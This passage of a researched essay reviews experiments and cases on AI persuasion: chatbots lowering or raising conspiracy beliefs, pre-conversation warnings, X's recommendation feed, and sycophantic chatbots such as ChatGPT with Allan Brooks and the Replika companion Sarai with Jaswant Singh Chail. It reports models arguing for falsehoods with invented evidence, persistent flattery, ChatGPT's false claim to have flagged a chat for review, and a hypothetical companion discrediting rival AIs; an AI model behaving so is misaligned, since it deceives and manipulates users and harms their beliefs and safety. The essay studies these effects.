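In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper behind these figures. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis code had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the summary still gives a reduction of about 20 percent that remained after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The effect therefore looks solid, but the two-month figure comes from one experiment with about 750 people.

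It is unclear why the effect lasted so much better than the effects of political persuasion. One possibility is that a conspiracy belief often rests on a few factual claims. A man who learns that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge can't easily go back to treating the waving flag as evidence, even after he has forgotten who told him about the rod. An argument for a tax cut doesn't refute the arguments against it, and he will probably hear those again soon. Another possibility is that the effect lasted because the AI was mostly right, and anyone who looked up its claims afterwards found support for them. If so, the effect probably wouldn't last as well when an AI argues for a falsehood.

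The conversations also had less effect on people who considered the theory more important. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4). People who have built a large part of their lives around a belief are likely to be in this group.

### How much depends on facts

*Just the Facts* tested individual features of this kind of conversation. In the first of its two experiments, with 1,290 believers, the researchers changed one feature at a time and compared the results with those from a close copy of the original conversation.

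| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the original. Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 11 September attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific, checkable claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

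The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half of the effect. A friendly tone might therefore add a point or two. But it can't account for most of the effect, since the AI told only to inform was much less warm and did just as well.

A second experiment, with the newer model GPT-5.2, tested how much the back-and-forth matters. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's stated reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent.

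This complicates Barnes's case for AI upkeep. She expected an AI's influence to come from the hours it spends with people, as a friend's does. Here, one well-informed letter produced most of the effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also found that the conversations worked when people thought they were talking to a human. A human who knew enough might do about as well, but few people know the evidence on the moon landing, the Kennedy assassination and vaccine trials well enough to answer any believer they meet. So the AI's advantage over a propagandist may come at least as much from its knowledge as from its patience.

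None of these versions tested a message that ignored the person's reasons. The closest comparison is in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the researchers recruited people with conspiracy beliefs about two recent attacks, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to an AI about their own theory, and others read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and citations. An early version of the paper, which covers the Trump attack, reports that belief was 0.38 SD lower after the conversation than after either the fact sheet or an unrelated chat.

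After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, the people who had talked to the AI about the first attempt were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second. The AI had never discussed the second attempt with them, so they must have retained something more general than specific facts. The researchers' analysis of the conversations suggests that the AI had encouraged critical thinking and caution as well as rebutting claims with facts, possibly because few facts were available in the first days after the shooting.

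In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, participants said before the conversation how many of the people close to them shared the belief. In the quarter with the most agreement around them, belief fell by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 points in the whole sample. The trend toward smaller effects among people with more agreement around them could have been due to chance. So a good argument can still reduce a belief that someone's friends share, though those friends may weaken its effect. The experiment had no follow-up, so it doesn't show whether friends talk the person back into the belief over the following months.

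### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

The same abilities can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had to rate it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. The median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes.

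| AI model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The experiment had no control group that talked about an unrelated topic, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in such groups. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to deceive people. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

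On average, then, the falsehoods persuaded about as well as the truth. But in the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7 percent that far. Many people came to think the theory might have some truth to it, but few became convinced believers. An AI trying to win loyal followers would need convinced believers, or would have to use further conversations to convince the people who only thought the theory might be true.

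The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The posts were never actually published. Still, participants seem to have been reluctant to publicly endorse beliefs they had only just acquired, which is a reason not to treat a 20-point shift in belief as evidence of commitment to the theory.

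### The correction a few minutes later

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave a correction to everyone whom an AI had tried to mislead, so that they would not leave the study with false beliefs. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one.

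In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during the correction and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o as the persuader, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's rating of the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the persuasion, then fell to 10 after the correction.

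A second AI can therefore undo what the first one did, at least under very favourable conditions. The false belief was only minutes old, and nobody had yet told a friend about it or joined a group because of it. The persuading AI could not reply to the correction. The correcting AI had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions, so it could rebut the specific claims that had been made. A friend or rival chatbot trying to help someone who has spent six months with a persuasive companion would have none of these advantages, although a rival chatbot did help at least one user outside these experiments stop believing a chatbot's false story.

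It is also hard to tell which part of the correction lowered belief. Learning that an AI has just lied to you might be enough to make you reject what it said, without any rebuttal. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because the researchers obviously now wanted them to. Participants gave their last rating straight after the corrective conversation, so the correction's effect might have faded by the following month.

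People's trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after the persuasive conversations, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. An AI that increases its users' trust in AI in general may therefore make it easier for another AI to correct their beliefs later. This would not help if users trusted only one particular companion, especially one that had warned them against other AIs.

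### Warnings before the conversation

Warning people beforehand is simpler than correcting them afterwards, which requires someone to notice that they need it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short paragraph before they discussed politics with an AI. It explained that AI models can have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60 percent). In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

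*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more partisan warning. Participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. Transcripts show that people who had seen the warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests how it worked.

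In that experiment, however, the AI was correcting what most economists consider misconceptions, such as the idea that trade deficits make a country poorer, so the warning protected those misconceptions. An AI designed to keep its users could do the same by telling them that rival assistants are politically biased. If the 28 percent reduction carried over, that one sentence would make every later correction 28 percent less persuasive. This would be a mild form of keeping rival voices out, since users would still hear them but give them less credit.

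Warnings don't always work this well. They failed in a *Science Advances* study of AI writing assistants whose biased suggestions nudged users' opinions. The disclosure in *Just the Facts* also made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as big as that of either successful warning.

The failure with writing assistants may have more to do with how the AI influences people. A reader who is on guard can look for flaws in a chatbot's argument, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants seem to have done. But a writing assistant suggests the next few words, and someone who accepts them has written the sentence himself, with no opposing argument to examine. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the same warning on both kinds of AI. If it is right, warnings would help least against an assistant that drafts a person's emails and summarizes the news for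 them.

The wording of the warning matters too. Everyone in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had agreed to a consent statement saying that information in the study might be inaccurate, and false claims still shifted their beliefs by more than ten points. Orchinik and Rand note that their warning may work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, than for political opinions. In all these experiments, people read the warning shortly before a single conversation. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening would have to keep it in mind through months of ordinary, helpful answers.

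### Whether a false belief is harder to keep alive

An AI can raise an undecided person's belief in a false theory about as easily as it can lower it, but the increase is probably harder to sustain. The best evidence for this is the fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which GPT-4o held a second conversation with every participant, including those whom the first AI had told the truth. Participants whom the first AI had misled moved back, while those who had heard accurate arguments kept their new view.

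The second AI was honest in both cases, though, and none of these experiments had a lying AI follow an honest one. Since the lying AIs were so persuasive with undecided people, they might also have undone much of the accurate persuasion.

No one knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them within minutes. The two-month follow-up covers only people whom an AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory. Leaving people misled for two months to find out would be hard to justify.

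Over a longer period, a lying AI has to keep its answers to new doubts consistent with its earlier claims, and the user can look some of those claims up. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed an unreliable AI less and less as the questions went on. An AI that sticks to accurate statements avoids this risk but is less persuasive. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds.

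Part of that drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o stopped promoting the theory and argued against it. When it did keep promoting the theory, it still had 64 percent of its usual effect, because it could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by about 11 points. Checking individual claims would do little to protect users from an AI that misleads this way, because they would need someone to supply the missing context. False beliefs are therefore probably harder to sustain only among people who still hear from an honest and well-informed source. For people who get all their answers from the AI that misled them, these experiments give little reason to expect the truth to have an advantage.

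## X's recommendation feed switched on and off

A recommendation feed can't answer objections as a chatbot can, but it can introduce subjects the user hasn't raised. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users turn off its recommendations, and a team of economists used the setting for an experiment. The experiment didn't directly test whether the feed's influence on political opinions remains after a user turns it off, though many reports of the results claimed that it does.

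### The two feeds

X's main page had two tabs at the time. The "Following" tab was a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, the default, was an algorithmic feed. It added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others, favouring posts that were likely to get a reaction.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's cooperation. The survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel and screened out anyone who used X less than several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey. About 76 percent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about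 seven weeks. Of these participants, 4,965 completed the final survey, and 85 percent of those said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The researchers assigned feeds at random, regardless of which feed people already used, so the study contained two experiments. The first compared people who had to switch from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people who had to switch the algorithm off with people who kept it on.

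### What changed when people switched

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on several questions, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
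- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 SD, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), for *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions but took only seven weeks to appear. The shift is more than three times what Kalla's covert chatbot achieved in eight weeks. However, the two experiments asked about different things, and about half the posts in these X feeds were political, whereas the chatbot could try to persuade its user only when the user mentioned economic policy.

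People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change. Their index moved slightly further to the right, by 0.017 SD, and the reported P value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. Switching off therefore probably reversed no more than a quarter of what switching on had done in the other group. A small sample can't explain this result, because this half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

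The averages for the four groups show the pattern more clearly than the differences do.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout (626 people) | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic (580) | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
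| Algorithmic throughout (1,918) | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological (1,841) | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

The last two columns are based on slightly smaller groups. The column on followed accounts is based on only about half of the participants, those who let the researchers see whom they followed.

### The accounts people followed

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people start to follow. For example, the algorithm shows someone a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees his posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows.

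The researchers paid some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, to see what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3 percent versus 21.5 percent) and fewer by news organizations (11.3 percent versus 26.7 percent).

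The extension also allowed a more direct test of the explanation. Because it recorded both feeds, the researchers could see what people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would find if they switched back to the chronological one. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This difference did not exist before the experiment. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if the groups were represented in proportion, about 70 of them had switched the algorithm on, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

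This is a case of changed surroundings, like the friendships that Bennington graduates made, but following an account takes far less effort than finding new friends. It should also be easier to undo than joining a choir or marrying, because a platform could show users the accounts its recommendations led them to follow and offer to remove them.

The followed accounts may be only part of the explanation, though. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points, less than the shift on any of the three opinion questions. The intervals are wide enough that the true figures could be equal, and people who already followed one such account may have added several more. But some of the people who changed their minds probably read the posts without following anyone, and this explanation gives no reason to expect their change to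 last.

The feed's algorithm had also limited people's exposure to other voices by ranking news organizations lower. When people switched it off, they saw many more news posts, especially from liberal outlets, but their opinions had not measurably changed after seven weeks. This is some evidence against the expectation that a belief weakens once other voices return. Perhaps people scroll past the news and read activists' posts instead.

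### The claim that the effect does not reverse

According to Nature's press release, *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026), the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that people kept their new following patterns after they switched back. Dolan also describes participants switching back.

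The experiment did not observe anyone whose views shifted after they switched the algorithm on and stayed shifted after they switched it off. The people who switched it on were still using it when they answered the final survey, so the 0.12 SD effect was measured while the persuasion continued. The people who switched it off had been using it since before the study began, and the researchers don't know what they thought before they first used it. The claim that the effect persists combines the two groups by assuming that the long-time users once went through the same shift as the newcomers and kept it when the algorithm was off.

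The table gives this assumption some support. The three groups that had used the algorithm resemble one another, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout differs from them. The averages should look roughly like this if the algorithm shifts people within weeks and the shift persists.

The results would look much the same if users who started on the chronological feed simply differed from those who started on the algorithmic one. Those on the chronological feed had all rejected the default. They were also somewhat older, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. People who choose their own feed might pay more attention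 to what is in it, and so react more when it changes. They might also react just as much when it changes back.

The effect on chronological users is puzzling. Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that the feed already favoured right-wing content. Because it was the default, many people who were avoiding it in 2023 had presumably used it before. If its effect never reversed, they should already have had most of it, and switching the algorithm back on should have done little. Perhaps they had stopped using the feed before it led them to follow anyone new, the algorithm had become more persuasive since Elon Musk bought the company, or the earlier effect had worn off.

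Two of Trump's four criminal indictments came in August 2023, after most participants had changed feeds. The people who had switched the algorithm off heard that news without it, but still ended up with about the same opinion of the investigations into Trump as those who had kept it on. An old opinion that was slow to fade would explain only part of this. The accounts they followed or the rest of their political outlook probably still influenced how they judged new events.

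Specialists who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the experiment and were mostly more careful than the press release. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, called persistence a hypothesis, and probably the study's most significant contribution. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said it was unknown whether the effect lasts, grows or weakens over a longer period. Widmer made a narrower claim to Dolan, that the changes to what people see on X "are not easily reversible", and the recorded chronological feeds support it.

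### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would start only with people on the chronological feed and randomly divide them into three groups for fourteen weeks. One group would never use the algorithm, another would use it throughout, and the third would use it for seven weeks and then switch it off. Surveys at seven weeks, at fourteen weeks, and some months later would show how much of the third group's shift remained. Because switching back would be randomly assigned, the test could show whether the effect persists in people who choose the chronological feed, even though such people are unusual.

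The researchers could also test the explanation by asking half of the third group for permission to remove every account those participants had started following during the first seven weeks. If opinions moved back only in that half, those accounts had been sustaining the change in opinion.

Such an experiment would have to be large. The one on X had just enough people to detect a shift of 0.12 SD reliably. Detecting a shift a third that size, which is about what remains a month after a conversation with an AI, takes nine times as many people, or more than 5,000 per group. That would be feasible for X, but hard for academics who have to find volunteers among the minority on the chronological feed.

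### The Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020

A larger experiment had already switched feed algorithms off and found no political effect. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from their usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months.

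The change was very noticeable to users. According to the project team's statement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), participants who kept the algorithm spent 73 percent more time on the platforms than the average American user. Those on the chronological feed spent only 37 percent more, which is about a fifth less time than the algorithm group. On Facebook, the chronological group saw 43 percent less uncivil content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in how polarized participants were on the issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

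The X experiment doesn't contradict the Meta experiment. Participants on X who switched the algorithm off didn't change their views either, and the experiment found no effect on feelings about the parties from switching it on or off. The new result came from switching the algorithm on, which the Meta experiment didn't test. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the two experiments complement each other.

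The results are equally compatible with two explanations. Facebook's algorithm may have had a lasting effect that persisted after it was switched off, or it may never have had much political influence. Political content made up only about 13.5 percent of what participants saw on Facebook and 5.3 percent on Instagram, compared with roughly half on X. The chronological feed may also have replaced one influence with another, since it showed participants more untrustworthy content and less abuse.

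*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists further explanations that the Meta researchers considered. Three months may have been too short, and the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so they could pass on posts that the algorithm had shown them. An experiment on individuals can't remove that influence. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) used a model fitted to political retweets in Italy to simulate what would happen if everybody changed at once. In the simulation, a chronological feed for all users made the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlap more. The model covers who retweets whom but not opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would change their mind.

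Another experiment from the Meta project, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, came closer to taking away people's supportive surroundings. For three months, it cut the posts that participants saw from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. Their attitudes did not measurably change. But participants still saw about two thirds of those posts, and their lives away from Facebook stayed the same.

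Leaving a platform altogether removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, and the evidence on its effects is a little different. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In another, before the 2020 election, deactivation lowered reported support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Both results fit the idea that followed accounts sustain opinions, but deactivation also removes friends' posts and frees up much time.

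### Opinions without a change of party

Switching X's algorithm on had no detectable effect on a combined measure of which party people identified with and how they felt about the two parties. The estimate was −0.004 SD, which the researchers describe as precise. Opinions about current events changed but party loyalty did not, as with the Fox News viewers who watched CNN for a month. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. That is possible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

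The feed could hardly have changed most people's party anyway. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. A Republican who comes to see the Trump investigations as an attack on people like himself is still a Republican, though he may be readier to defend his side than he was in July. A question about which party he identifies with wouldn't measure that change.

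Feelings about the other party can also change quickly when a feed targets them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to reorder 1,256 people's X feeds for ten days, showing them more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Graham reports that seeing fewer of these posts changed participants' feelings towards their opponents by more than two points on a 100-point thermometer. So the null result on X probably means only that seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not shift such feelings, not that they are fixed. A feed designed to make people hate the other party might have more effect.

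None of these experiments measured loyalty to the platform or to the activists whom people had begun to follow. The closest measure is how much people used X. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 82.1 percent used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Using an app slightly more doesn't show that people would make sacrifices for it, but it does give the feed more chances to influence them.

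## Users led into false beliefs by a chatbot that answered their doubts

In 2025, journalists began reporting on ChatGPT users who repeatedly asked whether an extraordinary discovery was real, and ChatGPT said yes each time. These cases are the closest real examples of an AI answering people's doubts one by one, although nobody had designed it to persuade them of anything.

The cause was probably sycophancy, which Barnes had expected training on users' feedback to produce. After OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the resulting model flattered users and fuelled their anger, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

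### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years to get things like recipes and weight-loss tips. In May 2025 he asked it about pi. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

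Brooks was sceptical at first and pointed out that he hadn't finished high school. ChatGPT replied that this was probably an advantage because it gave him a unique perspective. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that after eight hours he asked whether he was crazy, and ChatGPT answered that he sounded like someone whose questions "stretch the edges of human understanding". Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real.

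Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman investigated Brooks's case for *The New York Times*. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks. If those figures are right, Brooks averaged some 14 hours a day and received a new reassurance about every six hours, a pace no cellmate or party agitator could have kept up alone.

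He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption, that he had found a message from aliens, and that ChatGPT was sentient. He ate little and saw less of his sons. Meanwhile, the chatbot told him that other people didn't understand how close he was to greatness, which gave him a reason to discount anyone who worried about him.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and ran automatic classifiers on part of it. Futurism reports that more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was unique. These figures come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. They are hard to interpret without the same figures for ordinary conversations, because a chatbot helping with a recipe presumably also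 agrees with its user most of the time.

Brooks had warned American and Canadian authorities, including the National Security Agency, about the danger to encryption. Nobody answered, and he began to lose confidence, even though ChatGPT could offer him explanations for the silence. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's chatbot Gemini, which eventually told him they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that none of them were real.

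Here counter-persuasion worked while the original AI was still available to reply. It also worked on a belief that was weeks old, whereas the false beliefs that a second AI corrected in experiments were minutes old. However, Brooks already had doubts when he asked Gemini for a second opinion, and he was lucky that it did not encourage the belief. Members of the support group he later helped to found have described similar trouble with Gemini and with Anthropic's Claude. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that when researchers in New York and London tested chatbots with a simulated delusional user, Gemini and xAI's Grok encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model responded more cautiously. Gemini may have helped Brooks mainly because it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him.

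ChatGPT kept misleading Brooks after he had given up the false belief. It repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it could not do. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim convincing enough to ask the company whether it was true.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on Replika, and news reports emphasized its encouragement. The judge's sentencing remarks, *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), give a more complicated account.

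Chail conceived the plan early in 2021, months before he joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. His main motive was revenge for the massacre that British-led troops carried out at Amritsar in 1919. He applied to the Grenadier Guards to get closer to his target, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November.

On 13 December he asked Sarai whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* reports that when he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai called this "very wise", and when he asked whether he would be able to do it, it replied "Yes, you will". He also asked whether its love for him was only programming. Sarai answered that it was a robot "through and through", then told him the next day that their love was real.

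But Sarai also contradicted the plan. When Chail said that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On 24 December it said it would never let him die, but in the same exchange it agreed that death would unite them. Sarai seems to have gone along with whatever mood Chail was in, since a persuader with its own plan would be unlikely to have said all of these things.

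The prosecution said Sarai had appeared to "bolster" Chail's resolve, RTÉ reports. One psychiatrist thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to Sarai's encouragement, and another thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. The judge recorded both opinions but adopted neither in his own conclusions. He found that Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, that he later became psychotic, and that he had a delusional belief that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot. He also accepted that Chail gave up the attempt because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, the only one of Sarai's replies that the judge tied to a particular action.

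After his arrest, Chail presumably had no access to Replika. By 5 February 2022, three male figures he used to see and hear had disappeared, but Sarai went away only after he started antipsychotic medication in March. Her persistence for more than two months is not clear evidence of a residual effect from the app, because Chail had heard a female voice since childhood and believed that the voice and the app were the same person. The app may mostly have given that voice a name and a face, in which case losing access to the app would not have removed the voice.

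### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

Chail was ill, and Brooks had no training in the subject he was discussing, but *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) argues from a mathematical model that healthy and careful people can also be led into false beliefs. In the model, a user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

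1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts that bear on the question.
3. It picks a reply. With probability π (the degree of sycophancy), it gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and it may invent a fact to do so. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
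4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a belief to new evidence. At first, Chandra and colleagues assume that she takes every reply to be an honest, randomly chosen fact.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated user started with 50 percent confidence in the false answer, and each fact had a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth. The researchers counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99 percent confidence in the false answer.

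Bayes' rule makes it easy to see how far she has to go. Every reply multiplies the odds in favour of one answer by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. If she has received *n* more misleading replies than accurate ones, the odds in favour of the false answer are

1.5ⁿ to 1.

Twelve extra misleading replies bring a user's odds on a false belief to about 130 to 1, or just over 99 percent confidence. An honest chatbot almost never brings a user to that level by accident. A chatbot that always invents support brings half of all users there, because it strengthens whichever opinion they happen to voice first. Even when the chatbot invented support only 10 percent of the time (π = 0.1), the rate was significantly higher than with an honest chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real models do this 50 to 70 percent of the time.

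Chandra and colleagues then test a chatbot that never lies but chooses which true fact to report. If the user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts favors the false answer, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent. If she voices the true opinion, the chatbot misleads her only when both facts favor the false answer, which has a probability of (2/5)² = 16 percent. If her confidence in the false answer is *q*, the chance that the next reply misleads her is therefore 0.16 + 0.48*q*. The table compares this with the other chatbots, using the model's numbers.

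| Confidence in the false answer | Next reply misleads: honest chatbot | Always sycophantic, but truthful | Always sycophantic, may invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (at the start) | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 77% (three extra misleading replies) | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 92% (six extra misleading replies) | 40% | 60% | 92% |

If a user is less than about 71 percent confident in a false belief, a conversation with the truthful sycophant tends to bring her back to the truth. Above that threshold, each reply is more likely to take her further away. If the chatbot is sycophantic only 60 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 85 percent. So an unlucky run of replies early in the conversation can push her past the threshold, even if the chatbot never says anything false.

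The second remedy is to tell users that chatbots flatter. In this version, the user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates its sycophancy during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an honest chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. When the chatbot was more sycophantic than that, the user could recognize it. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the risk was still above the baseline at π = 0.2 and above. For a user who knows about flattery, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that invents facts, probably because selective truths are harder to recognize as flattery.

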